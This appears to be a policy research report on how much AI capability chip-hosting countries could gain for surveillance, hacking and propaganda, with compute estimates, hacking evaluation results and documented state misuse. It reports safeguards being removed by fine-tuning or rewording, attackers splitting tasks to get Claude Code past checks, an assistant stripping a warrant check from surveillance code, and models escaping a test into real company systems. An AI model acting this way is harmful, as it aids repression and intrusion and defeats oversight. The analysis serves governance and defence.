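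A more recent Epoch AI estimate, based on chip memory, is that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. Host countries would mostly use open models, so the figure of billions is closer to their situation, although those agents would be less capable.

Dunnmon and colleagues, a group at Stanford, don't count workers at all. They propose a measure called gross domestic intelligence:

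gross domestic intelligence = intelligence per watt × the smaller of (power available, power the chips can use)

Intelligence per watt is the amount of useful model output for each unit of electrical power. The measure includes power because chips and electricity are useless without each other. The researchers argue that China is short of chips and the United States is short of grid capacity. A Gulf state with plenty of energy and few chips would be in China's position, and restricting its chip purchases would limit it directly. In a country where the grid is the bottleneck, extra chips would add little. However, the researchers measure intelligence mostly by the share of single questions a model answers correctly, which is a weak guide to work that takes days.

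Epoch AI's central estimate implies that one H100 equivalent does the work of about 15 people. At that rate, 760 H100s would match about 11,000 people, and 50,000 H100s would match about 730,000. Epoch AI's 90% range for the smaller cluster runs from about 600 to 475,000 people, which is too wide to be of much use for policy. Estimating the tokens needed for a specific task, as in the message-reading example, gives a narrower answer and makes the assumptions easier to check.

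### From copies to power

Epoch AI warns that its 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because models cannot do many tasks however much computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a year later, in November 2026, the group tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a system monitors a whole population. Suppose the message-reading system looks for 1,000 dissidents among ten million people, finds all of them, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else each day. That is about 100,000 false alarms a day, and 99% of the people flagged are innocent. If an officer needs five minutes to check each case, checking them all takes more than 1,000 full-time officers. A second model could reread the flagged cases with about 1% of the original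 computation, but this helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

A government that does not mind punishing innocent people can skip human review. It may even benefit from false alarms, if they frighten people into silence. The need for review therefore limits repression less than it limits work in a hospital or a tax office. In hacking, the result often shows whether an attempt has worked, so thousands of copies of a model can try different approaches and discard the failures, though each failed attempt may also alert the defenders.

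The work must also be divisible among many copies of a model. Reading messages divides almost perfectly, since one person's emails can usually be sorted without reading anyone else's. Planning a military campaign is much harder to divide because each decision depends on the others. The economist Phil Trammell argues in a piece published by Epoch AI that even millions of automated researchers might make limited progress if nobody can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. A general staff with 38,000 copies of Kimi K3 would face the same difficulty.

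Besides computing power, a government needs police officers to make arrests and a way to obtain the text. A day's messages for ten million people, at 10,000 tokens per person, come to roughly 400 gigabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but end-to-end encryption may keep the government from reading them on the network. It would then have to compromise people's phones or force the messaging companies to cooperate. Extra computing power helps most where the state already intercepts more than its staff can read.

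## Experiments on what more computing power adds to a finished model

A finished model does some tasks much better when it can use more computation. In British government tests of hacking, the best models could do jobs that take an expert about two hours, and with twenty times as much computation they could do jobs that take about fourteen. On a set of medical questions, 600 times as much computation made almost no difference. The gains are largest where a model can test its own answers, and each further gain takes more computation than the last.

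### Longer reasoning, more attempts and teams of agents

The simplest way to use more computation is to let a model write more before it answers. It can then work through a problem in steps, find mistakes and try other methods. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, compares this to giving an employee 100 minutes to write a report instead of ten, which will usually lead to a better report. An agent, which is a model that can also run programs and use other software, can spend the extra time testing its work.

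An operator can also run the same task many times and keep the best result. This requires a way to pick the best one, such as a test that a program must pass or a vote among the answers. Agents in a team try different approaches at the same time and message each other, so one agent's discovery can spare the others some work.

Longer reasoning became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) recounts that o1's score on a hard mathematics test rose as OpenAI let it use more computation. By December, the company's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Some of this computation was very wasteful. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

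### Hacking tests with larger budgets

Researchers have since run similar experiments on hacking, which is more relevant to misuse than puzzles and contest mathematics are. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran one with the company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how they let models use far more tokens than usual, up to 50 million per attempt in AISI's tests. A tool summarized earlier work so that a model could continue after filling its working memory. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. An average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

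The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. If going from 5 million to 10 million tokens adds five percentage points, the next five points take another 10 million tokens, and the five after that take another 20 million. The number of tokens used per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises, because a long run may continue well after the model has made a fatal mistake.

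AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon on hacking tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar result from Lyptus Research. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, measured at a 50% success rate, rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

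Longer tasks need more tokens. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asks whether the cost of agents' work is growing along with the length of their tasks. This matters because long hacking operations would stay expensive if costs grew much faster than task length. AISI's data suggest that costs don't grow that fast, at least in hacking and software, since the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the human working time. That measure counts only the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, so it leaves out the tokens used in failed attempts.

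The most direct claim about states comes from the security researcher Heelan, who concludes in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that the number of tokens a state can generate may soon limit its hacking more than the number of hackers it employs. Heelan gave two models from late 2025 a previously unknown flaw in a small piece of software and asked them to write programs that exploited it. They produced more than 40 working programs across six settings, most in under an hour. The hardest took 50 million tokens and about three hours, and cost about $150 including the attempts that ran alongside it. As the tasks got harder, Heelan ran out of money before the models stopped finding solutions.

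This requires an agent that can search for a solution without human help, and a fast, accurate and automatic check that can confirm when it has found one. Writing an attack program meets both conditions, because the agent can run the program on its own machine and see if it works. The target software in this experiment was at least ten times simpler than the equivalent part of a web browser, so the result may not hold for harder targets.

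Moving through a live network is different because a failed attempt can alert the defenders and end the operation. Simulations haven't yet shown how much this matters. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest network in all 12 runs with its safeguards off, but nobody was defending that network.

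### Which tasks gain and which do not

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared hacking with other kinds of work. For the five tests outside hacking, they gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow, with ten attempts at each task. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the attempts it learned whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual budget to the larger one.

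| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

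The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems and varied widely between models. The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets were already large. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two software tests by about 25%.

The HealthBench result is harder to dismiss, because every model stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. This may be because the medical answers depend on facts that a model either learned in training or didn't, or because the grading missed improvements. If the first explanation is right, more computation will not help with other questions that depend on such facts.

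Being able to resubmit answers helps models much more when they learn whether their answers were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, it raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and by only 9 points without it. On HealthBench, models without feedback sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Running many attempts has the same problem. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget among ten separate attempts instead of using it all on one long attempt, success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. But they counted a question as solved if any of the ten attempts got it right. A user without the answer key would have to guess which attempt was right, and would probably do worse. On FrontierMath, the same split raised success by only about 3 points, and several newer models did better with one long attempt.

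Small models can become less accurate if they reason for too long. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open-weight models with 32 billion weights on 60 math contest problems and found that accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), a web agent succeeded 83.3% of the time with a basic budget and 80.6% of the time with eight times that budget.

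More computing power also doesn't reliably make up for a weaker model. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) had agents lay out electronic circuits. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 34.5 million tokens per task, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with about a third as many. This is a problem for a host country that relies on open models, although the gap may be smaller in hacking. In 2025 open models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months on AISI's hacking tests, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed.

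### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest demonstration so far is in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method. OpenAI gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. About 100 agents first solved a related problem, on fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the earlier solution, and used its coding agent to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work produced about 130 billion tokens.

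OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites a higher estimate of $22 million.

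Some host countries already have enough chips to generate that much text. At the speeds estimated above for Kimi K3, 760 H100s would write 130 billion tokens in two to five days. Reading the agents' messages would also take computing power, so the real requirement is somewhat higher. These countries lack the model, which OpenAI had not released and which it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

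The Navier–Stokes run does not show how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI did not report a comparison run with fewer agents, switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through, and had staff steer the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an earlier result by an Anthropic model on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. That result took about sixty agents and 31 million tokens, about one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes output.

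Scale was useful here because a proof can be checked. A second model spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Thousands of agents could follow bad ideas, wasting only chip time, as long as one group succeeded. Even very capable models often fail. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the large batch of results OpenAI released in October came from about 4,000 attempted problems but made up only 372 families.

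Without an automatic check, people have to review the output. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave teams of agents broad research topics in optimisation and physical science and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in months. Some of the results had machine-checked proofs, but producing more of the others only added to the backlog for human review.

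A general staff would have the same difficulty with 10,000 campaign plans, since the only full test of a plan is a war. Political advice to a ruler is similarly hard to test. Propaganda is easier to test because a government can count clicks within hours, but clicks are weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind. If a surveillance model wrongly labels someone a dissident, the error may never be corrected. Of the misuses that worry Amodei, the parts of hacking that an agent can practice offline are closest to the Navier–Stokes case.

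### Ord's argument about chips and weights

Ord's 2025 report, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines the consequences if future improvements come mainly from inference rather than larger training runs. Users have to pay for extra inference every time they run the model.

Using more computation on each task reduces the number of copies that can run at once. If a model needs 100 times as much computation per task to reach a given level of performance, the same chips can do only one-hundredth as many tasks. The cluster of 760 H100s that could run 38,000 copies of Kimi K3 would run only 380 at that level.

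When each task uses more computation, stolen or downloaded weights become somewhat less valuable and having chips matters more, because the user still has to pay for inference. Running Kimi K3 on 32 rented chips costs about $560,000 a year. Doing the same amount of work with 100 times the computation per task would cost about $56 million a year, however the user got the weights.

Users who need only a few very good answers are an exception. Someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon, to use Ord's example, does not need to serve millions of customers. They can use 100 or even 100,000 times the usual computing power on a handful of questions, and may get answers from a weaker model that would otherwise require a stronger one.

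Ord also points out that inference can be spread over many sites, whereas training works best with all the chips in one place. Chips therefore become more important and large data centres less important, which makes it harder for outsiders to monitor or restrict computing capacity.

The condition in Ord's argument holds only partly. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises an essay in which he attributes most recent gains in reasoning to inference. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks, more reliably, and used fewer tokens per solved task on four of six tests. Developers can also use a model's long reasoning to train a new model that gives similar answers quickly, which Ord treats as a separate scenario. If a developer released the weights of such a model, a host country would get the improvement without more chips.

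### What this means for a host country

Ord's argument is mostly bad news for a country with few chips. Such a country can download the same weights as everyone else but gets less out of them, and chip suppliers keep some leverage over it. Its targets can also use computing power for defence, and the United States and China will nearly always be able to use more than it can.

A government with a short list of hard targets is in a better position. At the lower of the speeds estimated for Kimi K3, 760 H100s can generate 25 billion tokens a day, enough for about 500 attempts of 50 million tokens each, the largest budget in AISI's experiment with Irregular. The number of attempts is probably higher, because agents read much of that text instead of writing it, and reading takes less computing power. The model would still have to be capable enough for the task, as the circuit-layout results show.

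Adding chips would help less against any one target than their number suggests. Going from 760 H100s to 50,000, or 66 times as many, is about six doublings. If AISI's pattern continued that far, the chance of success would rise by six equal steps. But the larger site could attack 66 times as many targets with the original computing budget for each. A very large data centre therefore adds most to misuse on a large scale, such as hacking thousands of organisations or reasoning at length about everyone's messages. A government that wants to break into a few ministries may already have enough computing power.

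### Thresholds based on training

Several laws use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. Ord warns that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as capable as one above it. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times as much inference to match one trained with 10²⁷. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives a real case, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 although it took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, well under the European threshold.

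In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) defends training compute thresholds with data from several benchmarks. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the performance that models trained with ten times as many operations reached with 111,300 tokens. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla's summary gives a ratio of roughly 25. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any given inference budget, and every generation of models eventually stopped improving as that budget grew.

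At those rates, making up for a thousandfold difference in training would take between about 3,000 and 16,000 times as much inference. Ord's figure of 10,000 is within that range, but Ord and Ruiloba Portilla differ on whether a model can use that much computation. Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that a model would stop improving before reaching that amount, but they also show that newer models can generally use more tokens before that happens. Ruiloba Portilla's work was part of a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence relies on training thresholds.

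Ord also wants to keep the thresholds. Models with the most training benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still exceed the thresholds. He suggests testing models with large inference budgets and notes that the European code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account.

These laws were written for companies that develop models or put them on the market. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model and runs it for its own purposes does neither. Caparelli Piochi proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget a model can use, test it at that budget and keep logs of its reasoning in high-risk uses. For open-weight models, this declaration would appear in the developer's documentation, but it would not show how much computation a foreign government later uses to run the model.

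## Tests of the models such a country can obtain

In July 2026, the best open-weight model broke into a small, weakly defended simulated company network in one of ten attempts without human help, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. By November, a closed model could break into a much better protected network every time. On hacking tests, the leading open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months. That delay matters little to a government that wants to spy on its own people, but it may matter a lot to one that wants to attack well-defended foreign networks.

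### The assessment of Kimi K3

TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence. A few days before the release, two government bodies, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment used two tests.

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, and at the highest stage it can run its own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the highest stage, while the best closed models reached it on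 an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Its unfinished attacks would therefore be useful mainly to a government with people skilled enough to complete them.

The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. The table also includes two earlier closed models from Anthropic. Their results come from AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's April tests.

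| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Completed runs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed, February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| Best closed models as of July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

One success in ten attempts is a very rough measure of Kimi K3's ability to finish the attack. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from less than 1% to about 45%, so it could be as good as Mythos Preview or much worse. The average number of steps is more informative, and by that measure Kimi K3 is close to Opus 4.6.

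Even a 10% success rate could be useful to a government with many targets. At the lower of the speeds estimated earlier, 760 H100s could run about 250 attempts of this length a day. If every target were as weak as The Last Ones, about 25 would succeed, with a confidence interval of one to about 110. Fewer would probably succeed against real networks than in this simulation. UK AISI and CAISI point out that The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, that the model is not penalized for setting off alerts, and that the designers deliberately left a route through the network.

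The assessors call their results preliminary. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, while their estimates for other models use many more tasks. The results are also several months old. Developers keep releasing new open models, and GLM-5.2 already has a successor, so the best open model in December 2026 is probably stronger than Kimi K3 was in July.

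### Safeguards in open and closed models

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either test. Other open models have done little better. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied after a few repeat requests. Stronger refusals might not help much, since a few dozen training examples can remove an open model's safeguards within minutes, according to a 2025 AISI finding cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

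The same paper notes that closed models have this weakness too if the developer lets customers retrain them. In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's retraining service to remove the safeguards from one of its models for less than 20 cents. But a customer who does this leaves a record with the developer, unlike a ministry that retrains Kimi K3 in its own building.

Developers of closed models have added protections as their models have become better at hacking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky and monitors more of their activity.

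These protections complicate the comparison with Kimi K3, because UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure what a model can do, but a foreign government can't normally buy the model in that state. It has to choose between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that it can make comply with every request. The test scores therefore overstate the closed model's practical advantage for hacking, unless the government steals the weights or gets round the developer's checks.

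### The closed frontier

In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published figures on how quickly closed models were improving. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best public model at the start of the year completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best model of eighteen months earlier. It got more than halfway, but no public model finished. A full attempt cost about £65. The models did much worse on parts of the attack for which they had little training data, and when they had to manage several processes at once.

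The NCSC was probably describing The Last Ones, because the agency's figure of £65 is close to the $85 AISI gives for a full run with Opus 4.6. If so, Kimi K3 matched the best public model in the NCSC's report within about four months of the report.

Mythos Preview had already become the first model to complete The Last Ones in April, and by July four publicly released closed models had done so. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and its builders did not deliberately add a way for attackers to get in.

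AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on this network from 10 to 13 November, with its cyber safeguards off, and published the results on 1 December. The model succeeded in all 12 runs. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

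According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the result shows that the models can compromise a more secure network by finding routes its designers did not intend. Both Astra models did original security research to get in, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are much stronger statistical evidence than Kimi K3's one in ten, because they put the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate at about 74%.

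The network was still easier to attack than it should have been. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an attacker who already had a foothold would. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems had only the security updates available before September 2026. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a small network has fewer ways in but is easier to navigate.

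Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more cautious. It reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. However, the same model broke into Zero Energy every time, and AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened. The setup error may explain part of the difference, and the two organisations may also mean different things by "hardened".

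A government can easily afford a few hundred dollars per attempt, and open models can cost even less to run. Based on the developers' list prices, AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A host country that wants GPT-6.2 Astra's results can pay for the computing power, but it can't get a version of the model without safeguards.

### How far open models lag

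The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well on the same test, and count the months between their releases. AISI did this with its simulated networks and with 70 short hacking tasks, which range from some that suit a technically minded beginner to eight that need more than ten years' experience. The Kimi K3 row below compares the average steps reported for Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6, a comparison that AISI did not make.

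| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

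AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This range is for the best open model on each test, and DeepSeek V4-Pro falls outside it on The Last Ones. Open models seem to be further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, though AISI tested long attacks on only a few simulated networks and treats those results as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas a government's own engineers would.

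Open models' lag in months can shorten without the difference in ability shrinking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July, and by September GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI. In less than a year, the best closed models went from getting about halfway through The Last Ones to breaking into Zero Energy every time. At that pace, an open model can be only five months behind and still fail at most of what the best closed model can do.

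These measurements describe past progress, so they don't show when an open model will match today's best closed models. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open model will match it between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3's single completed run suggests that open models are partway to repeating them. The lag could also grow if Chinese developers stop publishing the weights of their best models.

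### What waiting costs a government

AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their systems before an open model lets anyone exploit them. Software makers seem to be using the time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that they issued security updates at record rates over the summer. A government that waits six months for an open model will find that some of the flaws it hoped to use have been fixed.

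However, many organisations install updates late or not at all. According to Martin, the NCSC said in November that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing, some run on cheap open models, exploited no new kinds of weakness. A small newspaper or an exile group may be no better protected in six months than it is now. Against targets like these, how far a government's model trails the frontier matters little, as long as the model is good enough to get in. The lag matters much more if the target is a large bank or a foreign intelligence agency that defends itself with the latest closed models.

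A government loses even less by waiting for a better model when the use is surveillance, because it can store the messages it intercepts and reread them later. A 2027 model might catch people who wrote carefully enough to evade a 2026 model. At the volume assumed earlier, a year of messages for ten million people takes up about 146 terabytes, a modest amount for a data centre.

### Persuasion, interception and choosing targets

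AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only on hacking, and AISI says its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities. A high ExploitBench score doesn't show that a model can write good propaganda, and Kimi K3 could still be able to sort people's emails despite its failures in a web browser's code.

Other abilities are also harder to test than hacking. A fair test of how well a model reads intercepted messages would need thousands of real messages in the local language, including slang and jokes, and reliable information about who wrote them and why. Few outside researchers have such data, but a secret police force has years of case files. It could use them to measure its own error rate without publishing anything, though the files may be wrong about who was guilty.

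A model's ability to persuade can only be tested on people. The most useful experiment would compare text from the model with text from a human propagandist and check some weeks later whether readers had changed their minds. Testing target selection would require records of what was at each location at the time, which armed forces usually keep secret. A model can also follow its instructions perfectly and still recommend an unlawful strike, so measuring accuracy alone would not be enough.

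### What the hacking tests leave out

No one was watching the network in either The Last Ones or Zero Energy. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team to investigate alerts and shut the attacker out. The tests therefore don't show whether a model could stay hidden for the weeks or months that espionage often requires. Irregular tested how well models avoid detection, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, against 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. Models may be improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

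Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents show that the models can get into some real networks, but provide little evidence about whether they could get into those of organisations with good basic security.

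Another gap in the testing is attacks on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial control systems, but AISI notes that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The test therefore showed little about the model's ability to damage machinery, for example if a government used it to sabotage a neighbour's power stations.

The tests also measure a model working alone, which a government's hackers would rarely need it to do. According to Zorz, AISI said that a person steering the model, better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models help a human attacker. On average, Kimi K3 stalled halfway through The Last Ones. An experienced operator could perhaps get it past the difficult step and let it continue, so it may be considerably more useful to a state with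 good hackers than its score suggests.

A state without good hackers would get less from these models. In the espionage campaign Anthropic detected in 2025, the model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check its work. Somebody must also choose the targets and interpret the stolen documents. The NCSC judged in an earlier assessment that in the near term only highly capable states would have the money, training data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations. It added that open models probably make it easier for others to build similar tools. Open models have improved a great deal since then, but a government that downloads one still needs experienced intelligence officers.

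## Recorded cases of governments misusing AI models

Only one well-documented case closely fits the concern about countries that run models but do not develop them. According to Anthropic, Mali's state intelligence service has a phone surveillance system, built by a single consultant, that uses language models on local machines. Nearly all the other known cases involve either the government of China, which has its own frontier developers, or a government that used a closed American model over the network.

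Most of the evidence comes from reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about accounts they have banned. The longest, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable it found, so they are not a sample of typical misuse. Outsiders can check little of this evidence. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic makes claims that "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking questions.

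### Surveillance and repression

The Malian system is called Lakana 360. According to Anthropic, the consultant, who probably works in Bamako, used its model Claude in place of a team of engineers. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, and flags anyone who uses encryption. When an intelligence officer enters a phone number, a language model writes a dossier on its owner. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the part of the system that writes the dossiers.

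Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not affect the finished system because it runs on other models. The company does not name the models or the machines, and it includes no response from the Malian government. It cites findings by Human Rights Watch and the US State Department that Mali's security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, but it does not connect Lakana 360 to any particular arrest.

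The system probably needs little computing power, because the language model writes dossiers only on request. If the service wanted 1,000 dossiers a day, each based on 100,000 tokens of records, one server with eight H100s could process all the records in about half an hour at the speed LMSYS measured for a DeepSeek model. Mali's case therefore shows that a government can use a local model for repression, but not that a large data centre enabled this.

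Iran's security agencies used Claude. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Both units fed data into a central system called Arman, which stores people's national IDs, beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to write a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but complied with many requests to write surveillance software.

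In Chinese cases, such work was part of an office routine. A police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after the student reworded the request, it named ten private citizens for measures that included coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic also writes that a religious affairs intelligence unit shrank from many teams of analysts to one office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The detailed case study describes one operator's workflow and gives no staffing figures, which weakens the claim as evidence that models can replace staff.

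None of these operations needed the best available model. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) notes that every surveillance case involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos. Open models are only months behind, so they are probably good enough for most of this work.

### Hacking

The most detailed account of a government using AI to hack is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It covers a September 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign while banning accounts, and disclosed it in November.

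The attackers built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A human entered a target, and the program split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to several copies of Claude. The attackers also claimed to work for cyber security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them, and then stopped until a human approved the break-in. Once inside, it collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Humans also decided when to use stolen passwords to move further into a network and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

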